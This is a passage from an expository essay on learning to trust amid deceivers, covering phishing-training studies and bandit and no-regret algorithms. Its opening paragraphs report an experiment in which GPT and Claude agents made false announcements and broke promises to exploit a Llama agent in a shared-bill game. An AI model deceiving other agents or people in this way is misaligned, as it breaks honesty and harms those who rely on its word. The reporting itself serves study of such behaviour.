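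The largest differences appeared in a game about a shared restaurant bill. Five diners each order a cheap or an expensive dish, then split the bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish raises a diner's own payoff by 3.80, whatever the others do, and lowers each other diner's payoff by 1.20. Each diner earns 3.00 if all order the cheap dish and 2.00 if all order the expensive one.

A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round on average, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Letting the Llama agent announce last, after hearing everyone else, widened the gaps. The result may depend on the group's make-up, because Shi and colleagues report that two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned more than their partners.

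Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk. That fits the GPT groups, where the majority broke its word 79% of the time. It fits the Claude groups less well, because the majority there broke its word only 14% of the time, even though the gap was larger. The payoffs in the Claude groups are what we would expect if the four Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 52% of rounds. If so, the Claude agents mostly announced that they would order the expensive dish, and the Llama agent still subsidised them about half the time.

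The Llama agent rated its GPT partners 1.2 on average in the early rounds and 1.8 in the late ones, so it had recorded that they were unreliable. It rated its Claude partners 2.1 early on and 3.3 later, presumably because they usually did what they had announced. Its behaviour did not change enough in either case to close the gap. This resembles the behaviour of the students who called a chatbot unreliable just after following its advice.

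Agents did adapt in other groups. When GPT and Claude agents played together, about nine in ten falsely announced a cheap order in the first round. By the fourth round, all of them had learned to announce their expensive orders truthfully. Their ratings of one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although they were still ordering selfishly and earned 2.00 each, as they had from the start. False announcements in all-Llama groups did no harm, because nearly all the agents announced expensive orders and then placed cheap ones, which left everyone better off.

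None of this is the tactic of building trust and then lying when the stakes rise. The stakes were the same in every round, so the agents had no more important round to wait for, and lies were often most common at the start, before anyone had earned any trust. Broken promises became more frequent over time only when GPT agents played a game in which someone must volunteer to bear a cost. The rate rose from 10% to over 30%, but few of these agents had planned the deception in advance.

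The exploited Llama agents also could not leave the table or choose other companions, so recognising a bad partner was useful only if it changed what they ordered. In every round when an agent ordered the cheap dish, it would have earned 3.80 more by ordering the expensive one.

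## The price of learning from real losses

A learner that can refuse to deal is better protected than the Llama agents were, because it can stop its losses as soon as it recognises a bad partner. But refusing also stops the feedback, so a learner that wrongly distrusts a partner may never correct the mistake.

### Why mistaken distrust lasts

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold lids as well as hot ones. The paper argues that people and organisations can look averse to risk without disliking it. Because they repeat what went well and drop what went badly, they may abandon an option with variable results after a bad start, before its better results can show.

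The learner from the opening example gains 0.5 units from an honest dealing, loses 1 unit from a dishonest one, and deals only when it puts the chance of honesty above 2/3. This time it starts slightly warier, at Beta(3,1), which puts that chance at 3/4. It meets two sellers, each of whom would give it nine good results and one bad one in ten rounds. Seller A's bad result would come in the fourth round and seller B's in the first.

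| After round | Belief about A | Chance of honesty | Belief about B | Chance of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(3,1) | 0.75 | Beta(3,1) | 0.75 |
| 1 | Beta(4,1) | 0.80 | Beta(3,2) | 0.60 |
| 4 | Beta(6,2) | 0.75 | Beta(3,2) | 0.60 |
| 10 | Beta(12,2) | 0.86 | Beta(3,2) | 0.60 |

The learner earns 3.5 units from seller A and loses 1 unit to seller B, whom it drops after one round. If it had kept dealing with B, it would have reached the same belief about B as about A and earned the same 3.5 units.

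Each good result moves the record one step away from the point where the learner stops dealing with a seller, and each bad result moves it two steps back. If the seller is honest with probability p, and p is at least 2/3, the probability that the learner will ever drop him is 2(1 − p)/p. That is 22% for a seller who is honest nine times in ten and 50% for one who is honest eight times in ten, although dealing with either is profitable. If p is below 2/3, the learner is certain to drop him eventually. The learner therefore drops every seller it should avoid, but also many it should keep.

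A learner that starts with more trust mistakenly drops fewer mostly honest sellers. With a Beta(5,1) prior, it drops only 4% of the sellers who are honest nine times in ten, but it loses 2 units instead of 1 to every seller who always cheats.

Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, applied the same reasoning to first impressions. People are more likely to seek out those they like, so a bad first impression lasts longer than a good one. A bad impression is more likely to change if the two people keep meeting anyway, as colleagues in a shared office would. Denrell later showed, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, that the bias remains even if learners deal less often with counterparts they think poorly of but don't avoid them altogether. The bias also affects learners who follow Bayes' rule, most of whom end up underestimating an option.

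If the starting belief of Beta(3,1) is right about sellers in general, Bayes' rule still correctly estimates that sellers whose first result is bad are honest 60% of the time on average. Some of them are cheats, and others are good sellers who were unlucky. The learner can tell them apart only by dealing with them again, which it refuses to do.

### Cynicism about strangers

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested whether selective feedback also keeps people too suspicious of strangers. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants underestimated how trustworthy the people in the videos were, even when paid for accurate estimates.

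The experimenters then varied the feedback. PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* describes one group that learned what the other person had decided only if they had chosen to trust him, and another that learned it every time. The people who always saw the outcome became less cynical than those who got selective feedback or none. Each video showed someone new, so they were learning about strangers in general, as the pooled learner does with newcomers. Full feedback would have got that learner unstuck without further losses.

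A learner can be cautious about losses without underestimating strangers' honesty, though underestimating them might also help it avoid losses. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, on a follow-up study by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, mentions the theory that people underestimate strangers to avoid damaging mistakes, on the principle of "better safe than sorry". But the learner's threshold is already 2/3 rather than 1/2 because a loss is twice as large as a gain. If it also lowered its estimate of people's honesty to be safe, it would be counting the same danger twice.

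Cynics also don't seem to get much protection from their distrust. Behavioral Scientist's *Instead of Being Cynical, Try Becoming Skeptical* reports that they are worse than other people at identifying liars. Selective feedback could help explain this, since someone who rarely trusts anyone has fewer chances to learn which signs go with dishonesty. But people who are bad at spotting liars might also become cynical because others keep deceiving them.

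### When a loss is worth its price

The learner in these examples considers only the next round. A patient learner should also consider what it could earn later by using what it learns now.

Suppose a seller either always deals honestly or always cheats, and the learner puts the chance of honesty at 60%. The learner gains 0.5 units from an honest deal and loses 1 unit if cheated. Its expected result from one deal is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1, a loss of 0.1 units, so a learner that considers only that deal should refuse. But the first deal reveals which kind of seller it is dealing with. If there are ten rounds, the learner earns 5 units in total from an honest seller, while with a cheat it loses 1 unit and leaves. The expected result is then 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1, a gain of 2.6 units.

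With N rounds to play, a first dealing is worthwhile when the chance of honesty is above 2/(2 + N).

| Rounds to play | Chance of honesty above which a trial pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 2% |

With a hundred rounds ahead, the learner should try even a seller who is almost certainly a cheat. It will usually lose 1 unit, but it will gain 50 if the seller is honest. This calculation overstates the benefit of trying him because it assumes that one deal reveals whether a seller is honest. If honest sellers sometimes deliver badly, the learner needs several trials, and each may bring a loss. N also includes only the rounds in which the learner can still use what it learned. If sellers change their names after every deal, N is 1 for each name and the threshold returns to 67%.

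Patience doesn't justify every risk. With ten rounds to play and a 90% chance that the seller is honest, the learner expects to gain 4.5 units from honest dealings, so a trial is worthwhile only if the learner would lose less than 45 units by being cheated. This calculation is too favourable to a trial when a loss is ruinous, because a learner that has lost everything cannot use what it has learned. Someone who tries a hundred strangers, each with a 1% chance of ruining her, has only a 37% chance of avoiding ruin. Some learning algorithms guarantee a limit on the total loss from learning, but only if each single loss is also limited.

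The obvious precaution is to start with a small stake. If a buyer places a small order before a large one, she loses little if the seller cheats. This works against sellers who cheat regardless of the order's size, but works badly against those who stay honest until the stakes rise.

### Losses staged by an employer

Phishing messages pretend to come from a trusted source so that the reader will click a link, open an attachment or give away a password. A successful attack may do an organisation more damage than it can withstand, so many employers use fake phishing emails to teach their staff. Anyone who falls for one sees a page that explains the trick.

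Simulated phishing should be the ideal way to learn, since the feedback is immediate and mistakes do no damage. But employees who ignore the email get no lesson. And since each attack comes from a new sender, employees have to learn what deceptive messages look like in general rather than which senders to avoid.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight fake emails over 15 months. The company randomly chose half of them to see a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on a fake website. The page explained the exercise, pointed out the warning signs and offered a video and quizzes, but nobody had to read it. The company showed the other half no training page and did not tell them the email was fake.

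The employees with the training page did worse than those without it. They clicked on roughly 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with 5.2% (3,087) for the others, and took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155. Because the page appeared only after a failure, repeated failures are the best guide to its effect. In the group with the page, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other group.

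Telling people they had been misled made them more careful in the chatbot experiments, but here it apparently made them less careful. The page may have reassured them. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 43% of respondents who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This evidence is thin, because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, and not all of them remembered the page. But it would make sense for someone to become less careful after a mistake that turned out to be harmless.

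*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Over eight months, 19,789 employees received one fake email a month. The hospital randomly assigned them to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking, or to one of four training groups. The training was either a static page or an interactive exercise with questions, and either general or about the email the employee had clicked on.

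The trained groups did slightly better this time, with an average failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjustment for the emails people received and their earlier failures, the trained groups' odds of failing were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The improvement was probably real, but the choice of email mattered far more. The failure rate was 1.8% for a message about resetting an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about a new vacation policy.

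One reason for the small effect is that few people received the training. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, although 56% had clicked by the end of the eighth. If first failures accumulated at a steady pace, about three in ten employees had already failed when a typical later email arrived. The whole 1.7-point difference must have come from this group, so training would have lowered their failure rate by five or six points. Avoiding the early emails did not prove skill, because hundreds of people avoided the first seven and then fell for the eighth.

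The employees who got the lesson mostly ignored it. They ended more than half of the training sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24%. They were no less likely to complete a repeat session than a first one, so Ho and colleagues doubt that fatigue with the training explains the low completion rate.

An improvement of this size does little to protect an organisation if an attacker needs only one employee to click. Suppose the attacker writes to fifty employees who decide independently. If each has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 98.7%.

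### Whether better training works

Supporters of phishing exercises can reply that these employers used poor training, and Ho and colleagues found some support for this. In the interactive training groups, employees who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had not. But each additional static session an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failure.

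However, employees chose whether to finish the training, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues respond that careful people should then have done better after static training too. But employees only had to click a button at the bottom of the page to complete a static session, whereas they had to answer every question to complete an interactive one, so finishing the interactive session was a stronger sign of diligence. When Ho and colleagues compared the randomly assigned training groups as a whole, no format was consistently the best.

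Mandatory training doesn't clearly help either. The hospital required all employees to complete security training every year, and those who had just done it failed about as often as those who had done it a year earlier. In a later experiment that Lain also worked on, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training after a click brought small improvements, but according to Ho and colleagues, an email warning of the consequences of further failures worked equally well. If so, people may have benefited from the reminder that phishing exists and learned little from the lesson itself.

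The most favourable recent result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), in which employees received a first fake email in January 2024 and up to nine more during the year, and anyone who failed had to complete training. After a year, employees were half as likely to fall for one, according to Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025). NINJIO, a training vendor, reports in its article *Study* (2026) that the failure rate fell from 8.5% to 4.2% and that 70% of those who failed did not repeat the mistake.

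A comparison with January doesn't show whether judgement improved or the emails were easier to recognise, and the hospital's results show how much emails differ in this respect. The 70% is also less impressive than it sounds, because 69% of the employees who clicked on one fake email in Lain and colleagues' experiment never clicked on another, even though half of the participants had no training page and the page appeared to do harm.

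*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 19,341 university employees who received fake emails in up to 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click followed by a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked was sent to a training page, so the estimate can't separate the effect of the training from that of the click.

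By the higher of the two estimates, a click raised an employee's chance of clicking again by 11.1 percentage points when the next email used exactly the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or authority, and by 4.1 points when it shared none of them. This doesn't look much like learning, which should have protected employees best against a trick they had already fallen for. Employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the training page were also slightly more likely to click again than those who left within ten. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no penalty teaches people that clicking is safe, and responses to Lain and colleagues' questionnaire suggested something similar.

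They also found that the increase was only 0.1 points when the page dealt with the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the click and urged employees to report such emails. This is the best evidence that better pages would work, but the university had not assigned the pages at random. It used the emotional pages only with emails that aroused curiosity, and people who clicked on such emails were less likely to click again in any case. A trial that randomly assigned these pages could settle whether their design made the difference.

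Proofpoint, the company whose training platform the hospital used, has acknowledged that the large randomised studies found almost no benefit. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) still describes the value of phishing exercises as hotly debated. On present evidence, a staged loss seems to be a poor substitute for a real one, because people learn that they were deceived but have little reason to care.

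Warnings helped more, without requiring anyone to lose first. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, one third of the employees saw no warning on the fake emails and clicked 3,964 times. Another third saw a short warning that the email looked suspicious and clicked 1,427 times. A detailed warning did not work significantly better than the short one. However, the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant the email was an exercise.

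The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, which partly solves the problem of selective feedback. Employees who delete a suspicious email never find out whether it was genuine, but they can if they report it. Of the 7,191 emails that employees reported, not counting the fakes, 3,531 were harmless. All participants could learn of such mistakes, and half of them were also told when they had been right. Those who received this confirmation went on to report more emails.

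One person's report can also spare others the loss. Around a tenth of the reports on the fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. In the last five months of the experiment, employees' reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails.

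## Learning algorithms and the number of losses they allow

The losses described so far depended on the learner's rule and on what the deceiver did. Some rules have a proven limit on losses that holds against every deceiver who meets certain conditions. These conditions matter as much as the limits, because a deceiver who can keep taking new names can break several of them.

### A small suspicion is enough

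In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) studied a patient player whose opponents think there is some chance, however small, that he will always take one particular action. If that is the action he would most like to commit to, he can earn almost as much as if he had committed to it, just by taking it until his opponents expect it. The proof, set out in Manea's lecture notes *Reputation* (2016), shows that he can surprise them only a limited number of times. The same limit protects a learner from a deceiver who always cheats.

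Suppose the learner starts with a 5% belief that a seller always cheats. As in the opening example, it deals only when it puts the chance of honesty in the next round above 2/3, and so the chance of cheating below 1/3. If the seller then cheats, Bayes' rule divides the learner's belief that the seller always cheats by the chance it had given to cheating, so the belief more than triples. One loss raises it above 15% and a second above 45%. A third would raise it above 135%, which is impossible, so the learner must stop dealing after two losses.

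A learner that starts with belief μ in the hypothesis and deals only when it puts the chance of cheating below q can lose at most ln(1/μ)/ln(1/q) times, whatever else it believes about the seller. Here the bound is ln 20/ln 3, or 2.7. A learner that starts at 1% loses at most four times, and one that starts at one in a million loses at most twelve times. The bound holds unless the learner gives the hypothesis zero probability.

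A single honest dealing refutes the hypothesis that the seller always cheats, so this limit doesn't apply to a deceiver who builds trust first. The learner can handle this case by considering more hypotheses. Suppose it divides the 5% equally among 100 hypotheses, in which the seller deals honestly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 times and then always cheats. Each hypothesis starts at 0.05%. Honest dealings can't lower the learner's belief in the correct one, and each later loss more than triples that belief. The learner therefore loses at most six times (ln 2,000/ln 3 ≈ 6.9). The beta learner from the opening example would lose 51 times to a seller who started cheating after 99 honest dealings.

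Adding plans raises the limit on losses only slightly, because the limit grows with the logarithm of their number. But the limit holds only if the learner included the deceiver's plan in advance. It also counts losses regardless of their size and applies to each name separately, so a learner that gives every new name the same 5% can lose twice to each.

### Advisers who vote

Similar limits apply to a learner with many advisers. Suppose 1,001 advisers answer a two-choice question each round, and the learner sees the correct answer afterwards. One adviser is always right, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner follows the majority of the advisers who have never been wrong.

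Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of these advisers have given the wrong answer, and the learner dismisses them. At most 500 remain after the first mistake, 250 after the second, and one after the ninth. That adviser is always right, so the learner can make at most nine mistakes.

The advisers can start with unequal votes. If the one who is always right starts with a share w of the total vote, at most 1/2^m of that total remains after m mistakes. The remainder includes his share, so w is at most 1/2^m and m is at most log2(1/w).

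The limit holds even if one controller coordinates all 1,000 false advisers. Those that tell the truth for a while to avoid dismissal do no harm in those rounds. With a million false advisers instead of a thousand, the limit rises only from nine mistakes to nineteen. A deceiver therefore gains little from Sybil identities, provided that it has to register them all before the first round.

Real advisers make mistakes, so the learner should not dismiss them after one error. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) describes a standard method in which the learner lowers an adviser's weight after each loss and uses the weighted average of the forecasts. For some measures of loss, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any given adviser by at most (1/η) ln(1/w), where w is that adviser's starting weight and η depends on the measure of loss. If the advisers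 forecast numbers between 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared error, η is 1/2. With 1,001 equally weighted advisers, the learner's total loss then exceeds the best adviser's by at most 13.8, however many rounds there are.

These limits are low because the correct answer lets the learner check every adviser at once. If the 1,001 counterparts are sellers and the learner sees only the results of its own dealings, it can check only one at a time. Suppose that one seller is honest and the rest always cheat. The learner tries them in random order and never goes back to a cheat. The honest seller is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, so on average 500 cheats come before him. No other order is better if the sellers look alike. If the learner loses 1 unit to each cheat and gains 0.5 units from each honest dealing, it loses 500 units on average before it finds the honest seller and needs another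 1,000 rounds to earn them back.

### Names that arrive during play

A deceiver can usually register new names over time. The following arithmetic illustrates this case and is not a published theorem. It assumes that an adviser who is always right answers every question from the first round to the last and has a share w of the vote. All the newcomers who ever arrive share the remaining 1 − w. The learner sees the correct answer to every question, dismisses any adviser who was wrong, and leaves that adviser's share unused.

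The learner makes a mistake only if the wrong votes weigh at least as much as the right ones, which include the honest adviser's share, w. Each mistake therefore uses up at least w of the total weight available to newcomers, 1 − w, so the learner makes at most (1 − w)/w mistakes. If the honest adviser has 10% of the vote, the limit is nine mistakes. A deceiver can cause all nine if each newcomer he sends also has 10%, since a tie may be enough to mislead the learner.

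If every newcomer's vote counts as much as the honest adviser's, there is no limit on the number of losses. As in the opening example, the deceiver resets its identity by sending two new names in each round. It uses them to outvote the honest adviser and replaces them after the learner dismisses them.

A small change to the rule makes newcomers much less dangerous. The learner divides the dismissed advisers' votes among those who answered correctly in that round, in proportion to their current weights, instead of leaving the votes unused. When the learner makes a mistake, the wrong votes weigh at least as much as the right ones, so the honest adviser's weight at least doubles. The limit on mistakes is then log2(1/w) again. If the honest adviser starts with 10% of the vote, the learner makes at most three mistakes instead of nine.

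The change helps even if every newcomer gets a full vote. The honest adviser's weight doubles with every mistake, so the deceiver needs more and more new names to outvote him, and causing twenty mistakes takes more than a million. If names are free, the number of mistakes is still unlimited, but even a small fee per name would soon make the attack expensive.

Giving newcomers little weight hurts the learner when one of them is the best adviser. Mourtada and Maillard's method lets that adviser earn influence. In one version, all the advisers who arrive in round t share a starting weight of 1/t. If m advisers arrive in that round, the learner's excess loss over any one of them from round t to round T is at most (1/η)(ln m + ln t + ln(1 + ln T)). If ten advisers arrive in round 1,000, play ends in round 10,000, and the loss is again the squared error, the excess over any one of the ten is at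 most about 23, no matter how many others arrive later.

An honest new forecaster catches up because the learner can check his forecasts without relying on them, but a new seller cannot prove himself this way if the learner refuses to deal with him.

### Learning only from the chosen option

Computer scientists call the problem with selective feedback a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The learner picks one of k options in each round and sees only that option's result. In the adversarial version, an opponent may set the results in any way, so the proofs hold even if no option has a fixed chance of success.

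EXP3 is a widely used algorithm for this version. It picks options at random but favours those that have done well, and it gives more weight to each result from an option it rarely picks, to make up for the small number of trials. The randomness is essential, because an opponent who could predict the learner's choices could make every one of them fail.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an upper limit of √(7Tk ln k) on EXP3's expected regret after T rounds with k choices, when the loss in each round is between 0 and 1. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

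| Number of options | Limit on regret after 10,000 rounds | Limit on regret after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 312 | 3,115 |
| 10 | 1,270 | 12,696 |
| 1,001 | 22,002 | 220,022 |

Regret per round falls towards zero in every row, but much more slowly with many options. With 1,001 options, the limit after 10,000 rounds is useless, because the learner can't lose more than 10,000 by then. A deceiver with many names does much more harm under selective feedback than under full feedback, because the limit grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options under selective feedback, but only with the logarithm under full feedback.

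The learner can avoid this by treating all newcomers as one option and refusing to deal as the other. In the opening example, the learner's results range from −1 to 0.5, so the limit for two options grows by a factor of 1.5, to 467 units over 10,000 rounds. Always refusing earns nothing, so the learner's expected total loss is at most 467 units, however many names the deceivers use. A learner that starts afresh with each name could lose 10,000. EXP3 also keeps a small chance of picking each option, so unlike the pooled learner, it doesn't keep refusing newcomers forever.

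### Opponents who react

The limit of 467 units holds even if the deceiver reacts to the learner, because refusing earns zero whatever the deceiver does. But low regret doesn't ensure that the learner gets the gains it could have had.

A seller might be honest if the learner dealt with him in the previous round and cheat otherwise. A learner that refuses every deal for 100 rounds earns nothing. It has no regret in the usual sense, because regret is measured with the seller's behaviour held fixed, and he was ready to cheat in every round. But if the learner had always dealt, it would have lost 1 unit in the first round and gained 0.5 in each of the other 99, for a total of 48.5.

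Arora and colleagues call this kind of shortfall policy regret. It compares the learner's result with what it would have got by making the same choice in every round, with the opponent reacting to that choice. They prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent who reacts.

The proof uses an opponent who permanently punishes one first-round choice. He selects an option that the learner has some chance p of choosing in the first round. If the learner chooses it, every option gives a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise every option gives a loss of 0. Ordinary regret is zero either way, because all the options give the same loss in each round. Policy regret averages about p times the number of rounds. With two options, the learner has at least a 50% chance of choosing one of them first, so the opponent can make the learner lose in at least half of the later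 rounds on average. The learner can't prepare for this, because nothing in the first round distinguishes the punished option from the others.

Another opponent defeats EXP3 in particular by repeating its calculations and setting the loss from each option equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3 ends up choosing all the options about equally often and keeps losing at a steady rate, while a learner that stuck to any one option would have lost almost nothing per round in the long run.

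Arora and colleagues also showed how to limit policy regret against an opponent who remembers only the last m rounds. The learner divides the rounds into batches, makes the same choice throughout each batch, and treats the batch's average loss as a single result. The opponent's reaction to the learner's previous choice then affects only the first m rounds of a batch. With k options and T rounds, the limit on policy regret is about (m + 1)(7k ln k)^(1/3) T^(2/3). For two options, a million rounds and an opponent who remembers one round, the batches last about 47 rounds and the limit is about 43,000, or 4% of the most the learner could lose.

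This would work against the seller who reacts only to the previous round. It would be much less useful against a deceiver who watches for signs of trust over hundreds of rounds, and useless against one who never forgives. A deceiver who fixes his plan in advance, such as ten honest rounds and then cheating, doesn't react to the learner, so ordinary regret correctly measures the learner's performance against him.

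*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with low policy regret must also have low ordinary regret. The restaurant game that Shi and colleagues gave to language models is a counterexample. Suppose the other four diners always copy the learner's previous order. In the long run, the learner earns 3.00 per round by always ordering the cheap dish and 2.00 by always ordering the expensive one, so always ordering the cheap dish leaves no policy regret. Yet ordinary regret grows by 3.80 with every cheap order, because it is calculated as if the other diners would not have reacted to a different choice. The learner therefore needs some idea of whether its counterparts will react to its choices before it selects an algorithm.

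### Exploiting a learner with low regret

An opponent who knows how the learner adjusts can plan his moves accordingly. His Stackelberg value is what he would earn per round if he announced his strategy in advance and the learner then played its best response. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, he can earn almost this much per round against any learner whose regret per round falls to zero.

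If the learner has only two options, such as dealing and refusing, the counterpart can't get more than this in the long run, but that may be enough for him. In the opening example, a seller who wants to cheat as often as possible without losing the learner's business would cheat in slightly less than a third of the rounds. The learner would keep dealing with him and gain almost nothing. Low regret only guarantees that the learner does about as well as if it had always refused.

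With three options, the opponent can do better than the Stackelberg value, as Deng and colleagues proved by constructing a game. In the version below, 0.01 stands for any small positive number, and each cell gives the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
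| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. If he announced that he would play Bottom more than half the time, the learner would respond with Middle, and he would lose 2. If he plays Bottom at most half the time, he can't earn more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the learner picks whichever option would have earned it the most so far. EXP3 and several other popular algorithms, which researchers call mean-based, come close to doing this. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 rounds. Over the first half, Left would have earned the learner a total of 5, Middle −500 and Right 0, so the learner has been playing Left and the opponent has earned nothing. In the second half, Left's total falls below Right's within a few rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but its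 total catches up with Right's only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the opponent earns about 990.

The learner's regret is close to zero, because no single option would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. But if it had switched to Middle when the opponent changed, it would have earned almost 500. It didn't switch because of its long experience in the first half. The opponent exploited the same weakness as a deceiver who builds trust first, but didn't need higher stakes to do so.

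The remedy is a stricter standard called swap regret. For each choice the learner made, it measures how much more the learner would have earned by making one other choice in all of those rounds. In the 495 rounds when the learner played Right, it would have earned 495 more by playing Middle, so its swap regret is large. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. A standard procedure turns any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. With two options the procedure is unnecessary, because low regret already implies low swap regret.

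A learner is also safer when its loss is exactly the opponent's gain, as in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment. Low regret then limits the opponent to at most slightly more than the value of the game, which is the amount he could secure against any player. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, give the example of a goalkeeper who favours the side that would have been best to cover so far. A kicker who knows this can choose her side partly to influence his next dive. Earlier work showed that such an opponent can gain an extra amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the extra gain per round shrinks towards zero.

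That earlier work assumed that the learner sees exact results. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that noise in the results often doesn't protect the learner from being steered. Against common algorithms that adjust more slowly over time, the opponent can still gain an amount of the same order without seeing the noise. He needs to know the algorithm and its average response in the long run, and there must be a strategy that profits from that response. If he only repeats one fixed strategy, his extra gain stays below a constant under the conditions they study.

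The best plan can be hard for an opponent to find, but this gives the learner little protection. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that when the players' interests are not directly opposed, no fast algorithm can always find a plan close to the best one against a mean-based learner. The proof assumes that P and NP are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The result concerns the hardest cases in large games, and an opponent can do a lot of damage without the best plan. The plan in Deng and colleagues' game had only two steps.

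### Sellers with their own interests

So far the learner has taken its counterparts' aims as given, but it may be able to choose a rule that gives them less reason to deceive.

Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025), in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, consider sellers who can keep part of what each transaction produces. They designed a mechanism with an equilibrium in which every seller passes on as much as possible. The learner can then earn what the second-best seller produces on average, minus a regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds when the gaps between sellers are fixed. To get this honesty, the learner gives up the difference between what the best and second-best sellers produce.

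*Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) studies owners who list the same product many times. The platform earns a reward when a product does well, and the owner receives a share of it. UCB1, a standard algorithm, picks the product with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus, which is larger for products it has tried less often. The bonus keeps it from abandoning a good product after a bad start. But every copy gets its own bonus, so an owner with a poor product can get it chosen more often by listing it again.

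Shin and colleagues prove that under UCB1 an owner always gains by adding copies, whatever the other owners do. If owners respond by flooding the platform with copies, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it never learns to choose well. Shin and colleagues also simulated five owners whose products succeeded 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The revenue of the owner with the worst product rose almost in proportion to the number of copies he listed.

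The platform could remove the incentive by picking an owner at random and then one of his products. Copies would bring no extra turns, but the worst owner would get as many turns as the best. With these five products, the platform would earn 0.7 per round on average instead of 0.9, a regret of 200,000 over a million rounds.

Their two-level method, H-UCB, also picks the owner first, but based on his past results plus a bonus for owners it has seldom tried. It then picks among his products in the same way. All of an owner's copies share one bonus at the upper level, so he gains nothing by adding more, and he may lose if they make his best product harder to find. If every owner lists only his best product, the platform's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For the five owners, the formula limits regret to at most about 2,300 over a million rounds.

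This result assumes that owners understand that copying doesn't pay. In another simulation, all the owners listed copies anyway, and the two with the best products listed ten copies of their best product and 100 copies of each of two bad ones. H-UCB then did badly because the bad copies hid the good ones. Its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. A more robust version takes a random sample of each owner's listings and spends longer trying out the owners. It found the best product in this simulation, but did worse than H-UCB when copying was less widespread.

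When owners don't know which of their products is best, H-UCB can still give them a reason to copy, as Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi (2023) show in *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents*. An owner who can't tell his good product from his bad one might copy either. The platform becomes more likely to choose well among his products if he copies the good one, and less likely if he copies the bad one. UCB1 doesn't ensure that the harm outweighs the benefit on average, and H-UCB inherits this flaw. Their solution keeps the two levels but gives each product a fixed number of trials before the platform commits to the one that did best. Owners then no longer gain by copying, and the platform's regret per round still falls to zero.

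All these defences against copying require the platform to know who owns each listing. Shin, Lee and Ok consider this realistic because registering as an owner may require a bank account or social security number, which is much harder to duplicate than a listing. If one person can pose as many owners, each false owner gets its own bonus at the upper level, and the two-level method has the same weakness as UCB1.

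## How much a learner must remember

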